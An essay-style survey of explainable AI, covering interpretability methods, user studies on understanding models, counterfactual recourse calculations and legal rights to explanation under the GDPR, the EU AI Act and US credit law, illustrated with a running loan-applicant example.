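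Sullivan (2024) explains in *SIDEs* that physicists know the limits of the ideal gas law because they can add terms for the interactions between molecules and show that these terms make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. At high pressure the terms do matter, and physicists switch to another equation.

Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its builders assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. As a result, the model overstated how much farms contributed, and the builders later dropped the assumption. Both models contain falsehoods, but the falsehood in the nitrogen model affected what people wanted to learn from it. Sullivan finds that leading attribution and counterfactual methods also fail as idealizations, though she suggests remedies.

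The two sides' positions are closer than they sound. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends simplified explanations on the condition that users stay aware of where and how the explanations depart from the truth. For example, the lender's system stops adding points after ten years at an address. A surrogate that gives each year a weight of 1 is a good idealization for an applicant with two years, provided the lender states the limit. If the lender leaves it out, someone with eleven years might wait another year without gaining any points.

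Fleisher seems right that falsehood alone doesn't disqualify an explanation. But he is answering an in-principle objection to XAI, and he accepts that successful uses may currently be rare, partly because LIME and SHAP can disagree about which feature mattered most. Someone still has to find the limits of each approximation and explain them to the people who rely on it.

### From the model to the world

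Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a model might reveal little about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain from a real phenomenon to a model that predicts it to an explanation of the model. Scientists check whether the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and whether the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither check tests how the phenomenon itself works, so improving on both can't ensure that the explanation helps scientists understand it.

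Suppose the lender's model predicts defaults perfectly, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on years at an address. Moving house might make people more likely to default. Or people might tend to move after losing a job, and the job loss might cause the default. The model would predict equally well in either case, but paying borrowers to stay where they are would prevent some defaults only in the first case.

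Oh and Jin conclude that reliability and faithfulness can't by themselves establish how a phenomenon actually works. The two properties can support a hypothesis about how it might work, but only with outside evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment.

Boge and Mosig argue that XAI outputs can help scientists understand the world when they form part of a wider research process, but that the resulting explanations must be testable. Researchers can find a plausible story for almost any heatmap, so an explanation should predict something that its rivals don't, and a new experiment should be able to count against it.

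To make the idea precise, they borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

explanatory power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, assuming all earlier evidence. The measure runs from −1, where the hypothesis would perfectly explain the *absence* of the evidence, to 1, where it perfectly explains the evidence. To test rival hypotheses well, researchers look for evidence that scores close to 1 for one and close to −1 for the other.

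One of their examples is a network that classifies images of tissue as tumorous or not. A heatmap showed which pixels mattered most. The obvious explanation was that the network had learned to recognise cancerous cells, but it might have been responding to bright pixels instead. The researchers therefore stained the tissue with dyes that pathologists use to identify tumours, and the results agreed with the heatmap. Suppose the cancer hypothesis is 90% probable if the stain agrees with the heatmap and 10% probable if it doesn't. The explanatory power of the cancer hypothesis is then (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the bright-pixel hypothesis is the only alternative, its explanatory power is −0.8.

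This was a real test, but Boge and Mosig acknowledge that it tested a claim about the network, not about cancer. In another of their cases, heatmaps from a network that identifies a tumour subtype highlighted mucus-filled regions. This fitted the known mechanism of the disease, but scientists had used that mechanism to interpret the heatmaps, so the agreement was not a test of the mechanism.

Boge and Mosig take an example from drug research of an explanation that does concern the world. Pharmacologists wanted to know why some compounds act on two biological targets and others on only one. The classifiers they trained on one pair of targets typically did no better than guessing on another pair. This suggested that no general structural feature is responsible, and the pharmacologists then used attributions to look for features specific to each pair.

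### Taking a network apart

Biologists often explain why something happens by showing how its parts produce it. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), Rabiza argues that researchers can explain neural networks the same way. They divide the system into parts and tasks (decomposition), work out which part performs which task (localization), and sometimes rebuild the mechanism to check their understanding (recomposition).

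His clearest example is work by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. To learn how it detects curves, they sorted the neurons in its first five layers into families and traced the connections between them. Simple edge filters fed into neurons that detect fragments of lines, which fed into detectors for lines and slight curves, and finally into detectors for full curves. The researchers then set the weights of a blank network by hand according to this account and showed it the same artificial images. Its curve detectors closely resembled the ones InceptionV1 had learned.

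Single neurons are often a poor starting point for understanding a language model, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to re-describe the activity of 512 neurons in a small model as more than 4,000 "features". Individual features responded to, for example, DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret, and activating a feature changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

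Páez objects that a neural network is not a genuine mechanism, because it consists of mathematical operations rather than physical parts that act on each other. Rabiza replies that researchers can treat an account of a network as a sketch of a mechanism, which leaves out the hardware but is detailed enough for XAI. This disagreement may matter less than it appears, because someone who can rebuild a working curve detector by hand has passed Páez's own test of understanding, whether or not the detector counts as a mechanism.

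The example also counts against Páez's claim that nobody can verify the parameters in a network's hidden layers. A developer who has the model can read its parameter values, as the OpenAI researchers did, although Páez is right that many different values could perform equally well.

Rabiza accepts that the approach has limits. Some features may be too abstract for people to recognise, and most decision subjects lack the expertise to follow the details. Knowing what each part does may also not reveal the general rules that the whole system follows. Oh and Jin note that a more detailed account of a network's circuits is still only an account of the network.

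### Can people predict what a model will do?

If understanding includes knowing what a system would do in a new case, researchers can measure it by asking people to predict the system's output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, with 3,800 participants in total.

The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation varied. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some people could see the weight on each feature, while others saw only the prediction. For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

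The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights gained one kind of understanding, since they were better at guessing its predictions than the other groups (p < 0.001). Showing people the weights of the eight-feature model didn't help, and the people who saw them guessed worst of all.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people with the simple, visible model followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although on average they would have done better by following it.

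The researchers also included an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though the cause of the mistake was on their screens. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

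The later experiments suggest that people had too much to look at. Participants corrected the model's mistakes better when they made their own estimates before seeing the model. When the researchers pointed out unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

Predicting a model's output and catching its mistakes are therefore separate skills. To catch the mistake about the bathrooms, a person had to know something about apartments as well as the model. This weakens the hope that understanding will bring the other benefits of explanation, but it fits Páez's view that no single benchmark measures understanding.

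Páez cites other discouraging results. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heatmaps helped people very little in predicting how a network would classify new images. Van der Waa and colleagues found in 2021 that rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice, but not predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactuals alone helped with neither. Of the 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations in a 2021 survey, only 36 included a study with users.

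The self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested improved predictions, but the predictors were themselves language models, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations would improve a human reader's predictions.

### Is understanding worth anything if nobody uses it?

Wachter and colleagues wrote that explanations should help a person "act rather than merely understand". If a loan applicant learns which change would get her the loan, understanding the model as well might seem unimportant.

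Boge and Mosig answer this kind of objection with the history of scurvy. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, and in 1797 the British navy introduced a daily ration. But no one knew why the treatment worked, and for more than a century it kept failing unexpectedly because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper, or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Once scientists had identified vitamin C in the 1930s, they could explain the failures and produce the vitamin cheaply.

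According to this reply, understanding is valuable largely because people use it, but knowing what works can't replace it. A fact about what works may stop being useful when circumstances change, and people often can't tell in advance which change will matter. Both the navy and the applicant who moved for a better salary had this problem.

How much understanding a person needs still depends on the case. If the missed payment on her record was somebody else's, the applicant only needs to know that it counted against her and that correcting the record would reverse the refusal. Learning how the lender weighs income against years at an address wouldn't strengthen her complaint.

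## Explanations for action

On the pragmatic view, people want explanations in order to fix, change or decide something. An explanation therefore fails if it is accurate and the applicant who receives it understands it, but still does not know what to do next. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge work on explaining models by the actions it makes possible. They count work as actionable if it leads people to make decisions, outside the research itself, that they would not otherwise have made. They also grade it on how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested whether the action helps.

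The best argument for actionable explanations is that acting on an explanation helps test whether it is true. Researchers who study a network's internals can easily find a pattern that their own method of analysis produced. If a developer changes the model based on that pattern and the fault disappears, the pattern was probably real. Without such checks, researchers have little way to tell whether the field is succeeding, because they have no agreed standard like the shared benchmarks used to compare image classifiers. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

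An explanation that does well on the usual measures of quality, such as faithfulness, may still not answer its user's question. *Explanation for Whom?* points out that a developer and a regulator can study the same attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything.

Orgad and colleagues do not expect every project to produce immediate results. In 2021, Geva and colleagues found that some layers of a language model work like a memory that stores values under keys. They recommended no action, but other researchers later used the idea to develop ways of editing a model without fully retraining it. Anyone who had judged the work strictly by its usefulness in 2021 would have undervalued it.

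### Explanatory pragmatism

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define explainability relative to a purpose. They treat explaining as an act of communication that aims at understanding, and understanding as the ability to draw the inferences that some purpose requires. In their example, Mo can truthfully say he understands his fridge if he knows how to keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it, because the purpose is now to repair it.

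By their definition, a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences that matter for the purposes at hand. Whether a model is explainable therefore depends on the purpose as well as the audience. Nyrup and Robinson suggest four questions:

- Who needs the explanation, and why?
- What do they need to be able to infer?
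- What information would let them infer it?
- Who will provide that information?

Doctors using a tool to detect sepsis had little interest in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause. They wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support.

More information about a system doesn't always help people act on its predictions. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts congestion at a junction from activity in a car park across the city. The rule is simple and anyone can understand what it refers to, but a traffic planner who doesn't know why the car park matters can't tell when the rule will stop working. She needs to know more about traffic, not about the system. In other cases, a simpler model may be the best solution.

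In this framework, whoever makes or assesses the claim that a system is explainable sets the purpose, which may differ from what the audience wants. A lender might think its letters explain refusals well because applicants learn how to reapply, while a consumer group thinks they explain nothing because applicants can't spot errors. They disagree about what applicants *should* be able to do. The framework makes this disagreement explicit but doesn't settle it.

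*Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) revises the account to treat explanation as an interaction rather than as an explainer passing information to an audience. It draws on Activity Theory, which studies what people do in terms of their goals, tools and social setting. On this account, the quality of an explanation depends on how well it fits these, as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness. The paper's three cases cover feature attribution, interface design and classroom lessons about AI. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) similarly treats conversation as the process through which people make sense of a system, not just as a way to present a finished explanation.

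A lender writing a letter to a loan applicant can't know that she is thinking of moving. She might mention it in a conversation, and the lender could then warn her that how long she has lived at her address affects the decision.

### The nearest application that succeeds

Recourse is the most thoroughly studied use of explanations by decision subjects. It concerns how a person can get a better decision next time, whereas contestability concerns a decision already made. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe two ethical arguments for recourse. One is that people can plan their lives only if they can work out how to avoid another unfavourable decision. The other is that recourse gives people real options, provided they can act on the advice and it suits their circumstances.

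The standard technique comes from Wachter and colleagues, who search for an altered input that is close to the real one and produces the desired output:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- *x* is the applicant's actual data, and *x′* is the altered version that the search is looking for.
- *f(x′)* is the model's output for the altered version. The model's own weights stay fixed.
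- *y′* is the desired output, such as a score of 8.
- *d(x, x′)* is the distance between the real data and the altered version.
- *λ* is a number that controls how heavily the search penalises missing the desired output.

In practice, a computer finds the best *x′* for one value of *λ*, then raises *λ* and repeats the search until the output is close enough to the target.

The distance needs some way of comparing pounds with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest this one:

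d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input *k*. To calculate it, one finds the median value in the data, measures how far each person's value is from it, and takes the median of those distances. A change therefore counts as small if people vary a lot on that input. Adding up the absolute differences also favours solutions that change only a few inputs, and such solutions are easier to explain.

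Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that this scale reflects the lender's data, not the effort a change would take. Suppose two lenders use the loan formula from earlier. The median absolute deviation for income is £10,000 at both lenders, but for years at an address it is four years at the first and one year at the second. The applicant needs either £15,000 more income or three more years at her address, leaving aside the missed payment, which she can't undo.

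| | Distance to £45,000 income | Distance to five years at address | Nearest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 1.5 | 0.75 | Stay three more years |
| Second lender | 1.5 | 3 | Earn £15,000 more |

The applicant and the formula are the same in both rows. She gets different advice because the lenders have different customers.

### From changed inputs to actions

Wachter and colleagues' definition also holds every other variable constant and does not use knowledge of what causes what. They recognised that this could produce unrealistic advice and suggested, for example, calculating changes in income and career together. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) includes causes in the calculation and proves that changing the inputs a counterfactual mentions is, in general, guaranteed to produce the desired decision only if those inputs affect no other inputs.

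Instead of the nearest successful input, they look for the cheapest successful action:

A* = arg min over A of cost(A; x)

subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x), where x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here *A* is a set of actions, *A\** is the lowest-cost set that works, *x* is the person's current data and *h* is the model's decision. *F* is a set of equations describing how the person's features depend on one another and on background factors. *F⁻¹* recovers those background factors from the data, *F_A* is *F* after the actions have changed it, and *x_A* is the data that would result. Two further conditions require the actions to be feasible and the resulting data to be plausible.

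Their main example is an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000, and hers comes to $200,000. The ordinary counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects savings. The calculation has three steps:

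1. Work out U from the current data: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Change the salary, for example to $85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. An applicant who had only the counterfactual might have thought she needed $25,000.

Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the older approach recommended waiting six years, while theirs recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less. Across 50 people whom the models had classed as risky, the older recommendations required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures are calculated, and nobody followed the advice.

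The method also needs a complete and correct causal model, which lenders rarely have. For the German data, the researchers fitted simple linear equations. If savings don't rise with salary as the model assumes, the applicant who gets a $10,000 raise will be refused again. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), takes a probabilistic approach to this problem.

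Some actions change several inputs at once, as the loan applicant's move to another city did. Karimi and colleagues left such actions for later work, but the loan formula is simple enough to compare her options by hand:

| What she does before reapplying | Income | Years at address | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a £45,000 job without moving | £45,000 | 2 | 8 | Approved |
| Takes a £45,000 job in another city | £45,000 | 0 | 6 | Refused |
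| Takes a £55,000 job in another city | £55,000 | 0 | 8 | Approved |
| Takes the £45,000 job in another city and waits two years | £45,000 | 2 | 8 | Approved |
| Stays two years and gets a £5,000 raise | £35,000 | 4 | 8 | Approved |
| Stays three years with no raise | £30,000 | 5 | 8 | Approved |

The advice to earn £45,000 was bad for anyone who had to move, and it didn't mention the address. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar case in which a better-paid job resets a borrower's length of employment. They note that an applicant may not know that the lender considers the feature she is about to change.

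An applicant who can stay at her address, however, needs a smaller raise than advised. A raise of £5,000 is enough if she waits two years, because her time at the address also increases. Which option is easiest for her depends on facts about her life, such as how soon she needs the money and whether she likes her job. The lender doesn't have these facts, and Barocas and colleagues warn that collecting them would invade her privacy.

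Good advice can stop working because lenders retrain their models. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even if the model has changed since. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) addresses the case where the advice itself causes the model to change. If many applicants stay at their address just to qualify, time at an address may stop predicting repayment, and the next model may give it less weight. In the paper, advice is performatively valid if the updated model accepts everyone who followed it and would then have been accepted by the original model, regardless of how much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

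### Helping developers find faults

Developers can act on a model directly, so explanations might be more useful to them. A common fault is reliance on a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in the training data with no real connection to the task, such as the snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' example. Ordinary testing often misses these faults. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, the test data often contains the same pattern, so the model can score well by relying on it.

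The wolf example suggests that explanations can reveal such faults, but people already know that snow isn't part of a wolf. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations still help when people don't know what to look for. They trained models on images in which a single class had an added signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time.

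They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend deploying a dog breed classifier. Some participants saw heatmaps, some saw how much the prediction depended on named concepts, as measured by a method called TCAV, some saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned half the groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

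| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. Heatmaps and concept explanations made people more doubtful about it, which helps somewhat, but a median answer of 3 wouldn't be enough to stop a deployment. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. Those who saw influential training images gave the same median answer for both models.

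In separate tests, heatmaps also gave false alarms, highlighting the added signal when the model didn't rely on it. *Feature salience* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that a feature's salience affects explanations more than its usefulness for the task does. An explanation method may therefore highlight a bold hospital tag whether or not the model uses it.

Later work has not settled whether explanations reveal unknown signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduced a different way of measuring this and concluded that some explanations may be effective. In the experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which included a test with biased husky and wolf images, people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions with uninformative explanations than with no explanation.

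Explanations seem better for checking a suspicion than for forming one. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who suspect that a model relies on a particular signal to run the explanation on images that contain the signal, for the class they think it affects. Developers can also build the model so that people can act on what they notice. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students looked through the concepts a model used and marked the spurious ones, so that the developers could remove them and retrain the model.

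The same method can also fail at one task and succeed at another, so whether it "works" depends on what a developer wants it to help her do. Seeing influential training images didn't help people judge the dog classifier, but Orgad and colleagues cite research in which the underlying technique found mislabelled training data. In another study, researchers used it to identify harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data, and the robot then achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

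Explanations should also be compared with other ways of getting the same result. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than methods based on the models' internal workings. On the pragmatic view, a developer who only wants to change a model's behaviour should use the simpler method in such cases.

### Acting on a language model's own account

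Herrewijnen and colleagues apply the same standard to self-explanations. They think self-explanations are highly plausible and questionably faithful but could still be highly actionable. They suggest using them to put technical explanations into plain language, give decision-makers arguments to consider, and bring different points of view into group discussions. A doctor, for instance, could ask a language model for the evidence for and against each diagnosis and then decide for herself.

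To test this, they propose comparing people who receive self-explanations with people who don't, on measures such as accuracy, workload and the number of harmful decisions to override the system. They haven't run this experiment.

Their position on faithfulness is more cautious than the slogan suggests. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and want actionability to complement faithfulness, not replace it. Yet they also say that when a self-explanation is used as an argument, its value doesn't come from showing how the model reached its conclusion. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the need for faithfulness depends on the action.

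According to the reply from the loan officer's language model, the missed payment suggests trouble with existing debts. If the officer then asks the applicant about her debts, he is using the reply as a suggestion about her, which can be a good one even if the missed payment had no effect on the model's output. A developer who uses the reply to change how the model handles missed payments is relying on it as a description of the model, so if it is unfaithful, she will change the wrong thing.

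### Advice that serves the adviser

Advice can help the person who follows it and still hide what she most needs to know. Barocas and colleagues point out that a search for easy changes will leave out features that nobody can change. If a lender refused an applicant largely because of her race, it could still truthfully tell her that saving more would help, and she might conclude that the outcome had been under her control.

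A lender can also choose among true counterfactuals for its own benefit. It could tell an applicant which changes would qualify her for a loan at the interest rate most profitable to the lender. She might follow the advice, get the loan, and never learn what would have got her a cheaper one. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes a cooperative setting, in which the applicant accepts that the decision was sound and the lender reports honestly on its model. They regard recourse as a recommendation, not an explanation that gives reasons.

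Nyrup and Robinson consider an extreme version of this objection. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient won't wake from a coma, and the only purpose of explaining this is to help the family tell a coherent story about the illness. If the family believes in astrology, an account of the stars' influence might count as a good explanation. They accept this but reply that coherence is almost never the only purpose, because families usually want an account that is also true. A doctor who aimed only at coherence should be criticized for choosing the wrong purpose, since that choice would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative.

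The same reply applies to the lender. If the purpose is to help the applicant borrow on good terms, advice that steers her to an expensive loan is a bad explanation. If the purpose is to increase the lender's profit, critics can attack that purpose directly. This defence of the definition is reasonable, but it doesn't protect the applicant, who may never find out which purpose the lender had.

The applicant would be safer if she could ask how changes she chose herself would affect the decision. Barocas and colleagues discuss interactive tools that allow this, though lenders may resist them because enough queries would reveal the model. Huang and Grote propose allowing a limited number of queries, mainly to help people contest decisions. With even one query, about a £45,000 salary and no time at her address, she would have learned of the risk before she moved.

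## Explanations for protection

The best argument for treating explanations as safeguards is that the person affected by a decision may be the only one who can find a mistake in it and get it corrected. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant because her record includes somebody else's missed payment. The lender doesn't know the record is wrong, and its model scores it like any other. The applicant knows the payment wasn't hers, but she can't object to the entry unless she knows it counted against her. She needs an explanation that identifies the entry, rather than advice about her next application.

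Explanations may also protect people who never read them, as the US credit law's effect on lenders suggested. After something goes wrong, reasons help people work out who is responsible. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, point out that laws often try both to prevent harm and to allocate responsibility for it, and that these aims may need different kinds of transparency. They contrast this with XAI's emphasis on trust. Users have good reasons to accept an output if the system is trustworthy, and can place the blame for a wrong output if the system is accountable.

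### Enabling, technical and protective transparency

Hacker and Passoth sort legal duties to explain by what the explanation is supposed to do. Their chapter, *Varieties of AI Explanations Under the Law*, appeared in *XxAI* (Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues, 2022) and uses three main categories:

- *Enabling* transparency lets people exercise a right or make a decision. Hacker and Passoth find the rights-enabling kind in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.
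- *Technical* transparency helps developers improve a model, for instance by making it more accurate. They find it in contract, tort and banking law. (Tort law covers civil wrongs such as negligence.)
- *Protective* transparency helps a company to minimise risks and meet its legal duties. They find it in the same three areas of law.

A bank that learns why its model fails for self-employed applicants can put the explanation to technical use by repairing the model. If an applicant sues, the bank may also have to show that it took reasonable care, and using the explanation as evidence of this is a protective use. The protective function of explanations is broader than Hacker and Passoth's protective category because it also covers applicants who protect themselves by using a right to contest a refusal.

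Hacker and Passoth call the draft EU AI Act's transparency rule for high-risk systems "encompassing". Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, read the rule as having two aims. The first is to empower the system's user, here the bank and its staff, who should understand an output well enough to disregard or reverse it and should suspend the system when a risk seems likely. The second is to let the developer and the authorities check that the system complies with the Act. The applicant benefits from both, although she may never see an explanation herself.

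*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines what the law on fiduciary duties, data protection, and product safety and liability requires of explanations. It concludes that each area of law requires different properties and that current methods don't fully satisfy any of them, especially on correctness.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

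Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

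The word "solely" could have been a large loophole. A credit agency might say that it only calculates a score and the lender decides, and the lender might say that it only follows the score. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

It was also unclear whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because the phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the non-binding preamble. According to *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024), Selbst and Powles, among others, argued that the binding articles created such a right, while Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi saw only a narrower right to be informed about how the system works in general. In 2022, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* still treated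 the question as unsettled.

The CJEU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

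The CJEU held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and of its result. Its main argument was that this information is meant to protect people by letting them use their rights to respond to a decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it.

The judgment also sets limits on what counts as an explanation. A company has to describe the procedure and principles it *actually applied*, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It can't excuse itself by saying the system is too complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That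 is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment doesn't settle which counterfactual a company should choose.

CK also needed a way to check what the agency told her. A court-appointed expert had said that, to verify the calculation, she should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. But such a list contains other people's data, and the agency regarded its method as a trade secret.

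The CJEU ruled that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This weighing must happen case by case, so the judgment rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The ruling improves the position of applicants, but an applicant who loses the argument over secrecy has to trust someone else to check the explanation for her.

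### The AI Act and American credit law

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output and that significantly affect someone. According to *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* from Tech Policy Press, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 would therefore still apply if a loan officer signed off on the model's recommendation.

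It is less clear when applicants can start using this right. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The general date of application stayed at 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, but the rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III were postponed to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These systems include those for credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. A lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply.

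In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must either state its specific reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them. Terms.Law's *Automated decision-making and explainability* (2025) stresses that using an opaque model doesn't excuse a lender from this requirement, and that generic reasons such as "your score was too low" don't meet it.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the applicant can get | When it applies |
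|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Now |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a high-risk system's output, with significant effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputable until 2 December 2027 for credit |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusals of credit and other adverse actions | The specific principal reasons, in the notice or on request | Now |

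The American duty is probably the easiest to use, because a lender that leaves its reasons out of the notice has to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The GDPR probably gives more to an applicant who persists, since she can also get a copy of her data and demand that a person review the decision. For the woman with the mistaken missed payment, the copy of her data may help her more than the explanation.

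### What someone needs in order to contest a decision

The CJEU tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest, but it said little about what makes an explanation good for that purpose. Huang and Grote offer the most detailed account. They separate three purposes that people often bundle together:

| | Justification | Recourse | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | Using the model at all, for everyone | A future decision about one person | A past decision about one person |
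| Who does the work | Developers, institutions and experts | The decision subject | The decision subject |
| Attitude to the decision | Open | She accepts it as sound | She suspects an error |
| Loan example | "Time at an address predicts repayment" | "Stay three more years" | "That missed payment isn't mine" |

Contestability here means giving a decision subject information that would support a demand to revoke the decision, where "revoke" also covers reviewing, correcting or rerunning it. The definition deliberately refers to "information" rather than "explanation", because telling an applicant that the model was very uncertain about her case might help her without explaining anything. For simplicity, this account assumes that the decision is fully automated. If a loan officer had the final say, the applicant would also need to know how the officer used the model's advice.

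How strong the information has to be depends on what it is for. Under a *triggering standard*, the information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to require a review of the decision. Under an *overturn standard*, it has to be strong enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote adopt the triggering standard. Suppose the applicant learns that she would have qualified without the missed payment, and she says she never missed one. That should get her a review, but she would need something more, such as a bank statement, to have the refusal overturned.

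The lower standard seems right for a safeguard. If she had to prove the error before anyone looked at it, she would rarely get a review, because the lender holds most of the evidence. But the lower standard makes her dependent on the quality of the review, since a reviewer who only runs the same record through the same model will get the same answer.

### Discrimination, and the counterfactual nobody offers

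Huang and Grote then ask whether counterfactual explanations provide this kind of information, and work through cases where someone has good grounds to object.

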